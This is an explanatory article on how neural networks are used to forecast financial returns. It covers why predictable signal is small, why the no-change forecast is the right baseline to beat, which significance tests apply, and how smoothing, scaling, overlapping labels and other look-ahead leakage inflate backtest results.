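# Neural network forecasting of financial time series: evidence, pitfalls and the limits of predictability

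## What is being forecast and how little of it is predictable

Economists, computer scientists and investment firms use neural networks, a family of flexible statistical models, to predict the returns, prices or volatility of stocks, bonds, currencies and other assets. Their published results range from no skill at all to very large profits, partly because they test their models in different ways.

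Most serious work forecasts returns and leaves prices alone. Kelly and Xiu (2023), in *Financial Machine Learning*, a survey of the field, give two reasons. Prices drift, so their statistical properties in one decade are a poor guide to the next. They also differ in scale from one asset to another for reasons that have no economic interest. The return over a period is the percentage change in an asset's value, counting any income it paid:

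return = (price at the end + income) / (price at the start) − 1

A share that cost $100, paid a dividend of 50 cents and is worth $101.50 a month later has returned 2%. If a Treasury bill, the usual stand-in for a riskless investment, returned 0.3% in that month, the share's excess return was 1.7%. Volatility is the standard deviation of returns, a measure of how widely they vary.

Return forecasts have two main uses. One is to forecast a single series over time, such as whether the US stock market will do better or worse than usual next month. The other is to rank many assets at one date, which requires no view on the market as a whole. A model whose forecasts are all two percentage points too high can still rank assets perfectly, even though it fails at the first task.

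The two jobs also come with very different amounts of data. A market index has only several hundred monthly returns, and Kelly and Xiu warn that after a few research attempts on so short a series, nobody can plausibly call any of it unseen. Using individual stocks multiplies the number of observations by thousands. Gu, Kelly and Xiu (2018), in *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning*, had almost 30,000 US stocks over 60 years, with more than 6,200 in an average month. These extra observations add less information than their number suggests because stocks rise and fall together, so Gu and colleagues compare the number of predictors (the inputs known at the time of the forecast) with the number of months rather than the far larger number of stock-months.

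### Neural networks and their training

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Gu and colleagues give a small example with four predictors, which might be a company's size, its return over the past year, its volatility and its ratio of book value to market value. A "hidden layer" of five neurons sits between the predictors and the forecast. Each neuron multiplies each predictor by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and puts the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The forecast is a weighted sum of the five neurons' results plus another constant. Each neuron therefore has five adjustable numbers and the forecast adds six, for a total of 31.

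Without the hidden layer, the same diagram would show an ordinary linear regression. The nonlinear step lets the effect of one predictor depend on another, so last month's return can matter a great deal for small companies and hardly at all for large ones. More layers allow more complicated combinations, but the number of weights grows quickly. The deepest network in the study by Gu and colleagues has 920 predictors, five hidden layers and 30,185 weights.

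Training means finding good values for the weights. The program starts with small random values, computes forecasts for past months, and measures the average squared error. It then uses calculus to work out whether to raise or lower each weight to reduce that error, and adjusts all the weights slightly. It repeats this step many times, usually on a small random batch of data each time to save computing, a method called stochastic gradient descent. A network with enough weights can eventually overfit, which means that it matches its training data almost exactly, including the random noise, and is of little use on new data.

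To guard against it, researchers divide the data into three parts. They fit the weights on the training data and use the validation data to make choices about the model, such as how strongly to penalise large weights or when to stop training. In "early stopping", training ends once the error on the validation data begins to rise, even if the error on the training data is still falling. Because these choices depend on the validation data, the error there understates the error on new data. Researchers therefore measure the model's accuracy on the test data, which they haven't used to fit the model or choose its settings. Gu and colleagues began with 1957–1974 for training and 1975–1986 for validation, and tested on 1987–2016. Once a year they refitted every model, adding a year to the training data and moving the twelve-year validation window forward. They also trained each network from several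 random starting points and averaged the forecasts, since different starts lead to different weights.

A backtest simulates how a forecast or trading rule would have performed on past data. A walk-forward test, like the one here, is a backtest that repeatedly trains a model on past data and tests it on the period that follows.

The network described so far is a feedforward network, in which numbers pass once from the predictors to the output. It uses data from earlier months only if the researcher includes them among the predictors. A recurrent network processes a sequence step by step and carries a set of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. In the basic version, the influence of old inputs fades exponentially. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber proposed in 1997, adds gates that control how much of the state is kept at each step.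 A convolutional network slides the same small set of weights along a series, or across an image such as a price chart, so it responds to a local shape wherever it occurs. Transformers, the design behind large language models, compute how much weight each position in a sequence should give to every other position.

### Two yardsticks

Forecasters usually report accuracy as an out-of-sample R², which compares a model's squared errors on unseen data with those of a simple baseline:

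R² = 1 − Σ(actual − forecast)² / Σ(actual − baseline)²

A perfect forecast scores 1, a forecast no better than the baseline scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, used the average return up to the forecast date as the baseline for the whole market. Gu and colleagues used a forecast of zero as the baseline for individual stocks.

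The second yardstick concerns money. The Sharpe ratio of an investment is its average excess return divided by the standard deviation of that return:

S = average excess return / standard deviation of excess return

Over twelve months, the average excess return grows twelvefold, but its standard deviation grows only by a factor of √12 if the months are independent. The annual Sharpe ratio is then √12, or about 3.46, times the monthly one. Campbell and Thompson put the monthly ratio for US stocks since 1871 at 0.108, which is 0.374 a year. In the 1987–2016 test period of Gu and colleagues, holding the S&P 500 gave an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.51.

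### How small a useful signal is

The best network of Gu and colleagues reached a monthly R² of 0.40% on individual stocks. If forecasts have the right scale and the average return is close to the baseline, R² is the square of the correlation between forecast and outcome, so 0.4% means a correlation of about 0.063. Doubling such forecasts would lower R² to zero, and tripling them would lower it to −1.2%, without changing the ranking of the stocks.

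The signal looks even smaller when measured by how often the forecast gets the direction right. If forecast and outcome are jointly normal with zero means and correlation ρ, they share a sign with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, which is 52% for ρ = 0.063.

The course chapter *Machine Learning for Return Prediction* puts the monthly volatility of a single stock at roughly 10% and the predictable part at perhaps 0.1% to 0.5%. With a volatility of 10% and a correlation of 0.063 between forecasts and outcomes, forecasts typically differ from their average by about 0.6 percentage points, while outcomes differ from theirs by about 10. A sound model can therefore forecast a gain of 0.6% for a stock that then loses 9%.

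The evidence also builds up slowly. On a single series, it takes about 1,000 monthly observations, or more than eighty years, for a correlation of 0.063 to be two standard errors from zero. Scoring forecasts only on direction requires even more data, about 2,500 months to distinguish 52% accuracy from 50% by the same standard.

Such a signal can still be worth having. In a simple case that Campbell and Thompson analyze, each month's excess return is the sum of a constant average, a predictable part that varies around zero, and unforeseeable news. An investor who weighs average return against variance, and who cannot observe the predictable part, holds the same position every month. Her average excess return is S²/γ, where S is the market's Sharpe ratio and γ measures her aversion to risk. If she can observe the predictable part, she holds more when the forecast is high and less when it is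 low, and her average excess return rises to (S² + R²)/(γ(1 − R²)). The R² in the numerator is the gain from varying her position, and the factor 1 − R² in the denominator reflects the smaller risk that remains when she can foresee part of the variation.

Gu and colleagues restate the result as the squared Sharpe ratio of the timed position:

S*² = (S² + R²) / (1 − R²)

Both inputs must use the same time unit, so the market's annual Sharpe ratio of 0.51 becomes 0.147 a month, or 0.0217 when squared. The best monthly R² that Gu and colleagues found for the S&P 500 was 1.8% (0.018). Adding the two gives 0.0397, dividing by 1 − 0.018 gives 0.0404, and taking the square root gives a Sharpe ratio of 0.201 a month, or about 0.70 a year. (They report 0.71, presumably from unrounded inputs.) The formula slightly overstates the ratio because it averages squared Sharpe ratios month by month. If the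 forecasts were normally distributed, the ratio over the whole record would be nearer 0.68.

R² should thus be compared with the squared Sharpe ratio, not with 100%. Campbell and Thompson compare a monthly R² of 0.43%, from a forecast based on the ratio of smoothed company earnings to share prices, with a squared monthly Sharpe ratio of 1.2%. Using the forecast raises the investor's average return by about 36%. This overstates her gain, because part of the increase is compensation for taking more risk and the calculation leaves out trading costs.

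The same arithmetic can be used to identify results that are too good to be credible. A monthly R² of 25% on the S&P 500 would raise the annual Sharpe ratio from 0.51 to about 2.1, from trading a single index once a month. Campbell and Thompson think investors should suspect that regressions with a very high R² are spurious, because they would be "too profitable to believe". The highest credible R² depends on the horizon, because the squared Sharpe ratio grows in proportion to the length of the period. A yearly forecast can therefore have a larger R² than a monthly one and remain credible. On daily returns, an R² of just 1.8% would imply an annual Sharpe ratio of about 2.2 before costs.

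Timing an index gives one bet a month, whereas ranking stocks gives many. Richard Grinold's "fundamental law of active management", from 1989, describes what the extra bets add:

information ratio = skill × √(number of independent bets)

The information ratio is the average return above a benchmark divided by the risk taken to earn it. For a long-short portfolio, which buys the assets with the highest forecasts and sells short those with the lowest, the natural benchmark is cash, and the information ratio is the Sharpe ratio. Skill is the correlation between forecast and outcome. At a skill of 0.063, one bet a month gives an annual information ratio of 0.22, and a hundred independent bets a month give 2.2. The CFA Institute, which examines investment analysts, teaches this relationship between skill, the number of bets and the information ratio, along with some of its practical limits.

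The most important limit is that the bets must be independent. If a thousand stocks a month counted as a thousand independent bets, the same skill would give an implausible ratio of 6.9 a year. Menchero (2017), in *Rethinking the Fundamental Law of Active Management*, points out that many practitioners count every stock as a separate bet, which is right only if the stocks' returns are uncorrelated after the benchmark's influence is removed. He also reports a formula by Ding and Martin (2015) that allows skill to vary from one period to the next because the bets share common risks. Under this formula, as the number of stocks grows, the ratio approaches a ceiling equal to average skill divided by the standard deviation of skill. If skill averages 0.063 a month with a standard deviation of 0.1, a hundred stocks give about 1.5 a year, a thousand give 2.1, and no number of stocks can give more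 than 2.2.

An experiment in *Machine Learning for Return Prediction* supports this by adding an artificial signal to real stock returns, which still tend to move together. The signal has a standard deviation of 1% a month, against 9.68% for the rest of the return, so even a forecaster who knew it exactly would have an R² of only about 1.1%. A portfolio that bought the tenth of stocks with the highest true forecasts and shorted the tenth with the lowest still had an annual Sharpe ratio of 2.13 over 92 test months, before costs. Grinold's rule would have given about 11 if each of the roughly 900 stocks each month counted as a separate bet. Some of that gap arises because a simple long-short portfolio does not make the best possible use of the forecasts, but common movements among stocks are an obvious reason for much of the rest.

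### Why markets are unlike images and text

According to the efficient market hypothesis, prices already reflect the information available to investors. If many people could foresee that a share would rise 5% next week, they would buy it now and the price would rise immediately. That leaves only unforeseen news to move the price. Kelly and Xiu trace the idea to Paul Samuelson in 1965 and Eugene Fama in 1970. Versions of the hypothesis differ in whether they cover only past prices, all public information, or private information as well. The hypothesis allows average returns to differ from zero and to change over time. Investors may demand higher returns for holding shares in a recession, for example, and a model that tracks this change will have some forecasting power even if no share is mispriced. Even so, Kelly and Xiu expect predictability to be "small and fiercely competed over".

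This is an unusual setting for methods that became known for their results on images and language. A company can collect more photographs to improve an image classifier, but a forecaster has to wait a month for each new monthly return, and sixty years of data contain only 720 of them.

The signal is also far weaker than in image recognition, where a photograph of a cat contains nearly everything needed to label it. Gu and colleagues split the error of a return forecast into three parts: error because the chosen formula cannot represent the true relationship, error because there are too few data to estimate the formula's weights accurately, and error from news. A more flexible network reduces the first and tends to increase the second. The error from news makes up nearly all of the total, and no model can reduce it. This probably explains why their networks did best with three hidden layers,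 while researchers in image recognition have used as many as 152. Economic theory can help by leaving fewer weights to estimate, though a theory that is too simple discards signal along with the noise.

The relationship between predictors and returns may also change over time. Gu and colleagues fit a single function to all stocks and all months in the training data, which makes the estimates more stable. In their survey, Kelly and Xiu call it ambitious to assume that one function fits them all, given how much technology, regulation and investors' habits change. Older data therefore add observations, but some of them reflect market conditions that no longer hold.

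Finally, a price pattern can disappear once enough investors find it and trade on it, because their buying and selling moves prices until little profit remains. A backtest on data from the 1990s shows how a pattern performed when few traders used neural networks, so it may overstate the profit available now.

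## Choosing the target and the baseline to beat

Many papers forecast tomorrow's price instead of tomorrow's return, and their results look excellent. However, the no-change forecast, also called the naive or persistence forecast, requires no training and also has a small error. It predicts that each day's close will equal the previous one, and for the S&P 500 between September 2021 and July 2025, it was off by only about 0.8% on average.

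On a chart, the no-change forecast is the price line shifted one day to the right, so the two lines nearly coincide. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) explain in *Forecast evaluation for data scientists* that such charts mislead because readers notice the small horizontal distance between the lines, while the forecast error is the vertical distance on each day. A network that does little more than copy the latest price therefore also looks accurate on a chart.

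The correlation between forecast and actual prices is no better a guide. For the no-change forecast in that S&P 500 period, it was 0.9973, because a typical daily error of 53 points is tiny compared with the index's movements over four years. Even using yesterday's close instead of today's to predict tomorrow's would give a correlation of about 0.995 if daily changes are independent.

Dividing a price forecast by today's price and subtracting 1 turns it into a return forecast, which can be scored against actual returns. The no-change forecast then predicts a return of zero every day, and its R² is exactly zero when it is also the baseline. The out-of-date forecast predicts that tomorrow will undo today's move. Its squared error is twice that of no change, so its R² is about −100%. The errors in points are the same as before, since subtracting today's price from both forecast and outcome leaves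 the gap between them unchanged. R² differs because on prices it compares those errors with the index's swings around its four-year average, while on changes it compares them with a single day's move.

In *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?*, Upadhyay (2026) shows how much a model's score on prices can differ from its score on returns. He used networks already trained on large collections of time series to forecast US stock-index futures 5 to 120 minutes ahead. Every model's price forecasts had a correlation of at least 0.9996 with actual prices, but the no-change forecast had an even higher correlation. On returns, none of the 160 combinations of model, input format, horizon and market beat the no-change forecast.

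### Networks against no change on the S&P 500

The S&P 500 figures come from Sitaula and Opitz (2026), *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM*. They forecast the next day's close from nine inputs: the latest close, five economic and market series such as the unemployment rate, and three indicators computed from past prices. Their data run from January 2006 to July 2025, and they tested on the last 966 trading days. They compared five linear models with 24 configurations of LSTMs and basic recurrent networks, training each configuration 30 times from different random starting points, for a total of 720 networks.

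| Forecast | Error (index points) | Correlation with actual close | R² against no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 53.16 | 0.9973 | 0 |
| Ordinary linear regression | 54.83 | 0.9971 | −6.4% |
| Best linear model (lasso) | 54.63 | 0.9971 | −5.6% |
| Best LSTM | 54.06 ± 0.56 | 0.9972 | −3.4% |
| Best basic recurrent network | 53.97 ± 0.31 | 0.9972 | −3.1% |

The errors are root mean squared errors, and the ± figures are standard deviations across the 30 runs. The R² follows from the errors. For the LSTM:

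R² = 1 − (54.06 / 53.16)² = −0.034

None of the 24 configurations had an average error below 53.16. (Sitaula and Opitz also give 54.62 for their best recurrent network at one point, which conflicts with their own table but is worse than no change too.)

A neural network can easily do worse than a forecast of no change. If prices follow a random walk, meaning that each change is independent of the past and averages zero, any other forecast adds error. On a simulated random walk, Hewamalage and colleagues measured an error of 0.96 for the no-change forecast, 0.98 for a neural network and 1.01 for a random forest, which averages many decision trees.

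The S&P 500 study covers only one index and one split between training and test data. Its networks also had to forecast price levels, and the index rose from about 4,500 to more than 6,000 during the test, well above anything in the training data. A network trained on returns might do somewhat better, and Sitaula and Opitz suggest returns as a more suitable target.

### How an error of 55 becomes 34

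Earlier papers report large gains from deep learning on this kind of task. Sitaula and Opitz attribute much of the reported gain to three practices, which together can lead papers to report an average error of about 55 points as 34.

Smoothing the test prices has the largest effect, which Sitaula and Opitz put at 10 to 20 points. Wavelet denoising separates a price series into slow and fast movements and removes the small fast ones as noise. *A deep learning framework for financial time series* (Bao, Yue and Rao, 2017) applied it to six stock indices before training an LSTM, and reported that the model was more accurate and profitable than similar ones. Sitaula and Opitz cite that study as an example of the practice. They accept smoothing the training target to reduce noise. But if the test prices are smoothed too, the error is measured against prices at which nobody could have traded.

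If daily changes are independent, replacing each target close with the average of itself and the closes on either side reduces the error of the no-change forecast to √5/3 of its former size, or from 53 points to about 40. The forecast itself stays the same. Smoothing the inputs in this way would also give the model later prices, which is a form of leakage.

Reporting only the best run lowers the error by another 1 to 3 points. The best of the 180 single-layer recurrent networks had an error of 52.99, while the averages for those configurations ranged from 56.16 to 58.79. If only that run were published, the reported R² would be 0.6% against a no-change forecast. A real daily R² of that size would raise an index investor's annual Sharpe ratio from 0.51 to about 1.4 before costs, so luck in the random starting values can look like a valuable discovery. Thirty runs are probably enough to produce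 such a result. If errors vary normally between runs, the best of 30 is on average about two standard deviations below the mean, which would be 52.9 for the best LSTM. Trying many different models and keeping the best adds further bias of the same kind.

Leaving out the no-change forecast makes a model's error hard to interpret. A reader who sees only that an LSTM had an error of 54 and a linear regression 55 may conclude that the LSTM has learned something.

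Sitaula and Opitz report the fall from 55 to 34 without a table that breaks it down. This 21-point drop is near the top of what their separate estimates allow, so 34 is better read as a bad case than a typical one.

### Which baseline suits which target

The baseline is no change for prices and zero for daily returns on a single stock, which are nearly the same forecast. Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin (2026), in *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting*, justify the zero forecast on the grounds that it minimises squared error if the expected daily return is about zero, and absolute error if the median return is about zero.

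The stock market's average monthly return is too large to ignore when choosing a baseline. Against a baseline of zero, a constant forecast equal to the market's true average excess return has an R² of S²/(1 + S²), where S is the monthly Sharpe ratio. With the 1987–2016 Sharpe ratio of 0.147, the R² is 2.1%, more than the 1.8% that Gu and colleagues reported for their best forecast of the S&P 500. An investor can't use a constant forecast to decide when to buy, which is why studies of index returns use the historical average as the baseline. On daily data the same calculation gives only 0.1%, so the choice of baseline matters much less.

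For individual stocks, the historical average is a poor baseline because it is noisy. With a monthly volatility of 10%, the average monthly return over five years has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, which is larger than most stocks' true average monthly return. Gu and colleagues found that measuring their models against each stock's own historical average, instead of a forecast of zero, raised every R² by about three percentage points. The same forecasts from their best network would then have an R² of more than 3% instead of 0.40%.

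Measures of direction also need a baseline. *A Hybrid LSTM-XGBoost Framework for Multi-Horizon Stock Return Prediction* (2026) reports that directional accuracy rose markedly at long horizons, but attributes part of the rise to stocks usually going up over long periods. At those horizons, the baseline to beat is a forecast that always predicts a rise. Every model in the study had a negative R² against a simple average at every horizon.

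A subtler case is the rank correlation between one asset's forecasts and outcomes within a day. Upadhyay found an average of 0.19 for one network at 30 minutes, although the correlation was slightly negative when he pooled all the days. A trivial rule that predicts a return to the average price of the past 400 minutes scored 0.35. It still scored 0.33 when he gave every one-minute return a random sign, which destroys any real predictability of direction. This happens because a price well below the day's average, which nobody knows until the day is over, must usually have higher prices around it, including later ones.

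A baseline labelled "random walk" can also be weak. For prices, the term means forecasting no change, but applying "no change" to returns means forecasting that tomorrow's return will equal today's. If returns are independent, that forecast has twice the squared error of a forecast of zero. *Data-driven adaptive hybrid models for exchange rate return forecasting* may contain an example. For the euro against the dollar, the row labelled "Random Walk" has an error of 0.0074, against 0.0048 for the best model, which combines a linear model and a neural network. The same table reports Theil's U, the ratio of a model's error to a benchmark's, which is 1.003 for the best model. The implied benchmark, probably a forecast of zero, was therefore slightly better than every model for that currency pair. For the pound, the best model beat it by about 1%.

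### Exchange rates as a standard test

The no-change forecast is also missing from much of the general research on forecasting networks. Researchers often test new designs on the same datasets, which cover electricity, traffic, weather and daily exchange rates. The transformer Autoformer, for instance, forecasts exchange rates up to 720 days ahead from past rates alone. Its developers compared it with other networks but not with the no-change forecast, so Hewamalage and colleagues added that comparison.

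The no-change forecast beat Autoformer at all four horizons. At 96 days, its mean squared error was 0.078, against 0.149 for a rerun of Autoformer and 0.197 in the original Autoformer paper. At 720 days, it was 0.817, against 1.552 in the rerun and 1.447 in the original paper. Autoformer's R² relative to the no-change forecast was between −60% and −91% in the reruns.

A later network, FiLM, appeared to beat the no-change forecast at 720 days, with a published error of 0.727. Hewamalage and colleagues ran its code five times, averaging over five random starts each time, and got errors between 1.100 and 1.491. They list eight more papers that use the same exchange-rate data without comparing their results with the no-change forecast. When each new network has only to beat the previous one, a series of papers can report steady progress while remaining worse than no change. *FinTSBridge* (2025)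 notes that researchers often overlook the exchange-rate data or replace them with illness data, because exchange rates are harder to predict. Leaving the data out avoids the unfavorable comparison but also removes the only financial series from the standard set.

### Testing whether a difference is luck

A model that does beat its baseline may have been lucky. The Diebold-Mariano test, from 1995, compares the errors of two forecasts as follows:

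1. For each day, subtract the baseline's squared error from the model's.
2. Average these differences over the test period.
3. Estimate the standard error of the average. If forecasts look several days ahead, their errors overlap, so this estimate has to include the covariances between nearby days.
4. Divide the average by its standard error. If the two forecasts are equally accurate, a result beyond about ±1.96 should occur only 5% of the time.

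A common correction for small samples reduces the statistic. With 20-day forecasts and 200 test days, it does so by about 10%.

Sitaula and Opitz applied the test to averages of the forecasts from ten networks, which reduces the noise from random starting points. The LSTM average had an error of 53.90 points. Its squared error exceeded that of the no-change forecast by 79.5 a day on average, with a standard error of about 59, which gives a ratio of 1.35 and a p-value of 0.178. For the recurrent networks, the ratio was 1.15 and the p-value 0.250. The no-change forecast had the lower squared error in both cases, but the differences were too small to rule out chance.

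This doesn't show that the networks are as good as the no-change forecast. With a standard error of 59, the LSTM's squared error would have had to differ from the no-change forecast's by about 4% to be significant. Any credible daily R² is far smaller, so four years of data is too little to detect a realistic amount of skill in forecasts this erratic.

The Diebold-Mariano test is also hard on models that contain the baseline as a special case. A regression with all its weights at zero forecasts a return of zero. If returns are truly unpredictable, the fitted weights are pure noise, and the model will on average be less accurate than zero. A weak but real signal can disappear under this noise. Todd Clark and Kenneth West proposed a correction in 2007. For each period, with y as the actual return, b as the baseline forecast and m as the model's forecast, compute:

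c = (y − b)² − (y − m)² + (b − m)²

The first two terms give the model's gain in accuracy, and the third adds back the error expected from noise in its forecasts. The test statistic is the average of c over the test period, divided by the standard error of that average. A value above 1.645 is evidence of some signal at the 5% level.

With a baseline of zero, the formula reduces to c = 2ym, so the test checks whether the product of forecast and outcome is positive on average. Tripling every forecast doesn't change the test statistic but can push the R² below zero. A model can therefore pass the Clark-West test with a negative R² if its forecasts contain information but are too large. An investor who plans to use the forecasts without rescaling them should care more about the Diebold-Mariano result. Francis Diebold writes in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* that the Diebold-Mariano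 test was meant for comparing forecasts and that much of the later literature misuses it to compare models.

Recent comparisons mostly favour simple models over machine learning. Ho and Lin (2026), in *Machine Learning May not Outperform ARMAX in Forecasting Stock Returns*, used monthly returns on the Dow Jones index from 1959 to 2024. Their best machine-learning model did not beat linear models based on past returns and economic data, as judged by the Diebold-Mariano test. *Machine Learning and the Random Walk Puzzle* (2026) reports that four methods built from decision trees failed to beat a forecast of no change in the Canadian dollar. It cautions that the Diebold-Mariano test can miss real differences when the daily gaps in accuracy are correlated over time.

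Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin compared eleven networks on five large US stocks, forecasting daily returns up to 20 days ahead. Two of their ten reported tests against a forecast of zero were significant, both with a p-value of 0.042 and no correction for the number of tests. The larger gain was a 23% reduction in absolute error on Alphabet's shares. If returns are normally distributed, that corresponds to an R² of about 40% on daily returns, which is not credible. The result also conflicts with their description of their gains as on the order of a tenth of a percent. A calculation error or a quirk of the roughly 200 test days is a much more likely explanation than real forecasting skill.

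## Keeping future information out of the test

Researchers usually guard against a misleading backtest by training on earlier data and testing on later data, but this does not rule out leakage, the use of information that was not available at the time of the forecast. A study can train on data up to 2019, test on 2020, and still use a predictor dated 3 March that contains prices from 6 March. It can also assume a purchase at a price from before the signal existed. Every input and training label (the outcome a model learns to predict) must have been available at the moment of decision, and every assumed trade must have been possible then.

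### How future information gets in

Moving averages are the simplest example of how future information can enter a test. A five-day average return normally covers today and the previous four days, but many programs can also centre the window so that it runs from two days ago to two days ahead. If daily returns are independent, the centred average has a correlation of 1/√5, or 0.45, with tomorrow's return. The best network of Gu and colleagues had a correlation of about 0.063 with monthly returns, so one wrong setting can produce a signal several times stronger than that network's.

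Wavelets do something similar less visibly. The simplest kind, the Haar wavelet, takes prices in pairs. Removing the fastest movements replaces both prices in a pair with their average, so 100 on Monday and 104 on Tuesday both become 102. Monday's smoothed price is higher than its actual price, which reveals that Tuesday's price will be higher. Other methods, such as empirical mode decomposition, use more elaborate rules to split a series into slow and fast components, but they have the same problem. *A Novel Method Combines Moving Fronts, Data Decomposition and Deep Learning* (2023) explains that many researchers decompose the whole series first and only then divide the components into training and test data. Each new data point changes the components for earlier dates, so those components depend on later prices.

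According to *Deep learning models for price forecasting of financial time series* (2023), a review of work from 2020 to 2022, most models of this type are trained on data that includes future information. *WaVeFuse* (2026) describes this type of model as the dominant approach to combining networks for financial forecasting.

In a practitioner's experiment described in HackerNoon's *Can a Wavelet Transform & Stacked Auto-Encoders help improve a Long Short Term Memory predictor for Equity Indices?*, an LSTM without wavelets got the direction right just over 50% of the time. Accuracy rose to the mid or high 60s with a wavelet transform of the whole series, which let in future data, and fell below 50% when the author transformed the data separately at each step. Kinlay, in *Quality Research vs. Poor Research*, suspects the same error in the wavelet study by Bao and colleagues. He partly rebuilt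 their method, with decision trees in place of the LSTM, and got poor trading results, but he could not confirm the error without their code.

Decomposing each input window separately, as *VMDNet* (2025) does for electricity demand, keeps out data from after the window's last day. However, decompositions are least reliable at the edges of a window, and the most recent edge matters most for a forecast.

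Scaling can also leak future information. Networks train better when their inputs have similar ranges, so researchers often rescale each series. Suppose a share trades at $50 and peaks at $100 several years later. Dividing all its prices by that peak turns $50 into 0.5, while a share already at its peak gets a 1. A network can learn that low numbers come before large gains. To prevent this, researchers should compute the scale from the training data and apply it unchanged to the test data.

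Company accounts and economic statistics can leak future information into a backtest in two ways. The accounts for a year ending in December appear weeks or months later, so a backtest that uses them from 1 January gives the model figures that were not yet public. Gu and colleagues assumed a delay of at least four months for quarterly accounts and six for annual ones. Companies and statistical offices also revise their figures. If the first estimate of economic growth was 1% and the database now shows 2.5%, the backtest uses a number that nobody had at the time. A point-in-time database solves both problems by storing every version of a figure with its publication date.

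A list of companies can leak future information into a test even if every price is correct. If nine of ten shares gain 10% and the tenth becomes worthless, the average return is −1%, but a researcher who starts from today's list of companies sees only the nine survivors and a return of 10%. This survivorship bias particularly inflates the measured returns of rules that buy shares after a large fall, because the sample omits the companies that fell and never recovered.

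When labels cover several days, the last training labels can contain returns from the test period. Suppose a model forecasts returns over the next 20 trading days and is tested on forecasts made on days 1,001 to 1,200. The training label for day 1,000 covers days 1,001 to 1,020, and the first test label covers days 1,002 to 1,021. They share 19 of their 20 days, so their correlation is 0.95 if daily returns are independent. The predictors on the two days are also nearly identical, so a network that has memorised the training label can come close to the test label by repeating it.

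Marcos López de Prado's textbook *Advances in Financial Machine Learning* (2018) recommends two steps, purging and an embargo. Purging removes every training observation whose label shares a day with a test label, here days 982 to 1,000. In studies that use cross-validation, each block of data takes a turn as the test set and the model trains on data from both before and after it, so purging also removes days 1,201 to 1,219. An embargo drops a further stretch of training data after the test period, because conditions such as high volatility outlast the shared days. López de Prado suggests about 1% of the sample, or 20 days out of 2,000. A walk-forward test never trains on data from after the test period, so it needs purging but no embargo.

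Finally, a test can place a trade before the information behind it was available. Suppose a share opens at 100 and closes at 103. A rule that buys every share that rose that day, at that day's opening price, earns 3% on this one without any skill. The mistake is easy to make because daily price files put the open, high, low, close and trading volume in a single row with one date.

These errors, and smoothing the test prices, all occur in the data and code of the backtest. A pretrained model may also have learned about the test period during its earlier training, and this requires different checks.

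### How much each error adds

In *When Alpha Disappears*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) started from a clean backtest and changed one rule at a time. They used 439 stocks from the S&P 500 and 186 from the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies. In the clean version, inputs ended at the day's close, and at the next morning's open the portfolio bought the 10% of stocks with the highest forecast returns. They ran a walk-forward test for each year from 2016 to 2024, forecasting returns over 5 or 20 trading days and assuming a trading cost of 5 basis points.

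The six model families were a fixed momentum rule that ranks stocks by their return over the past 20 days, ridge regression (a linear regression that penalises large weights), boosted trees (small decision trees that each correct the errors of the previous ones), a feedforward network given data on related stocks, an LSTM and a transformer.

The "centred" version ended its windows for rolling statistics three days after the decision. The related-stocks version used returns from both before and after the decision to identify stocks that move together. Of the other three versions, one scaled inputs on the full sample, one assumed trades at the same day's open, and one assumed trades at the same day's close. The table shows the clean annual Sharpe ratio for US stocks at the five-day horizon and how much each error added.

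| Model | Clean | Centred windows | Same-day open | Full-sample scaling | Future links between stocks | Same-day close |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 0.49 | 0.00 | 5.41 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Ridge regression | 0.68 | 19.43 | 21.65 | 0.00 | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| Boosted trees | 0.57 | 20.11 | 22.83 | 0.01 | 0.04 | −0.03 |
| Feedforward network | 0.33 | 18.83 | 21.06 | 0.04 | 0.06 | −0.01 |
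| LSTM | 0.25 | 4.67 | 4.26 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Transformer | −0.20 | 9.19 | 6.09 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.41 |

Across both horizons, the clean Sharpe ratios ran from −0.20 to 0.79 in the US and from −0.01 to 0.93 in China. Even the best may reflect no forecasting skill, because the portfolios only buy stocks and so earn the general rise in the market. Zhang and colleagues also did not subtract the risk-free interest rate, which raises the ratios a little. With nine years of data, an annual Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 0.33, so the clean results provide little evidence of which model is best.

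The two large effects are far bigger than that kind of noise. They were similar or larger in China, where centred windows added 10.31 for the LSTM and 21.70 for ridge regression at the five-day horizon. The momentum rule helps to separate the two effects. It gained nothing from centred windows because it uses none of the rolling statistics they change. However, its 20-day return includes today's return, and using it to buy at this morning's open added 5.41.

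Across the four nonlinear models, full-sample scaling raised the ratio by an average of 0.09 in the US and lowered it by 0.01 in China. The transformer's gain of 0.38 is probably mostly noise, since the same change slightly lowered its ratio in China at the 20-day horizon. Other kinds of full-sample scaling can still be harmful. Dividing each share's prices by its own future peak, as in the $50 example, reveals which stocks will rise. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by using one mean and one standard deviation per input for all stocks.

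The LSTM and the transformer may have gained less from leakage because they had little training, rather than because they resist it. Each made only one pass through at most 12,000 training examples, and such a network may fail to exploit even a very strong signal.

The benchmark measures how much damage an error does, but not how often researchers make it. Most readers would be suspicious of a Sharpe ratio of 20, so the leaks that survive in published papers are probably weaker, perhaps affecting one predictor among many. Zhang and colleagues did not test such partial leaks, combinations of errors, revised data or overlapping labels. They also did not update their stock lists as the indices' membership changed, so the clean versions' ratios may be too high. The differences between the clean and faulty versions are less affected because both used the same lists.

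There is less evidence on how often leakage occurs. *Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference* (2026) cites a survey of trading agents built on large language models, which found that only a small minority of studies documented a time-ordered data split, an explicit model of trading costs, or their treatment of companies that disappeared. Poor documentation prevents readers from ruling out leakage, though it does not prove that leakage occurred.

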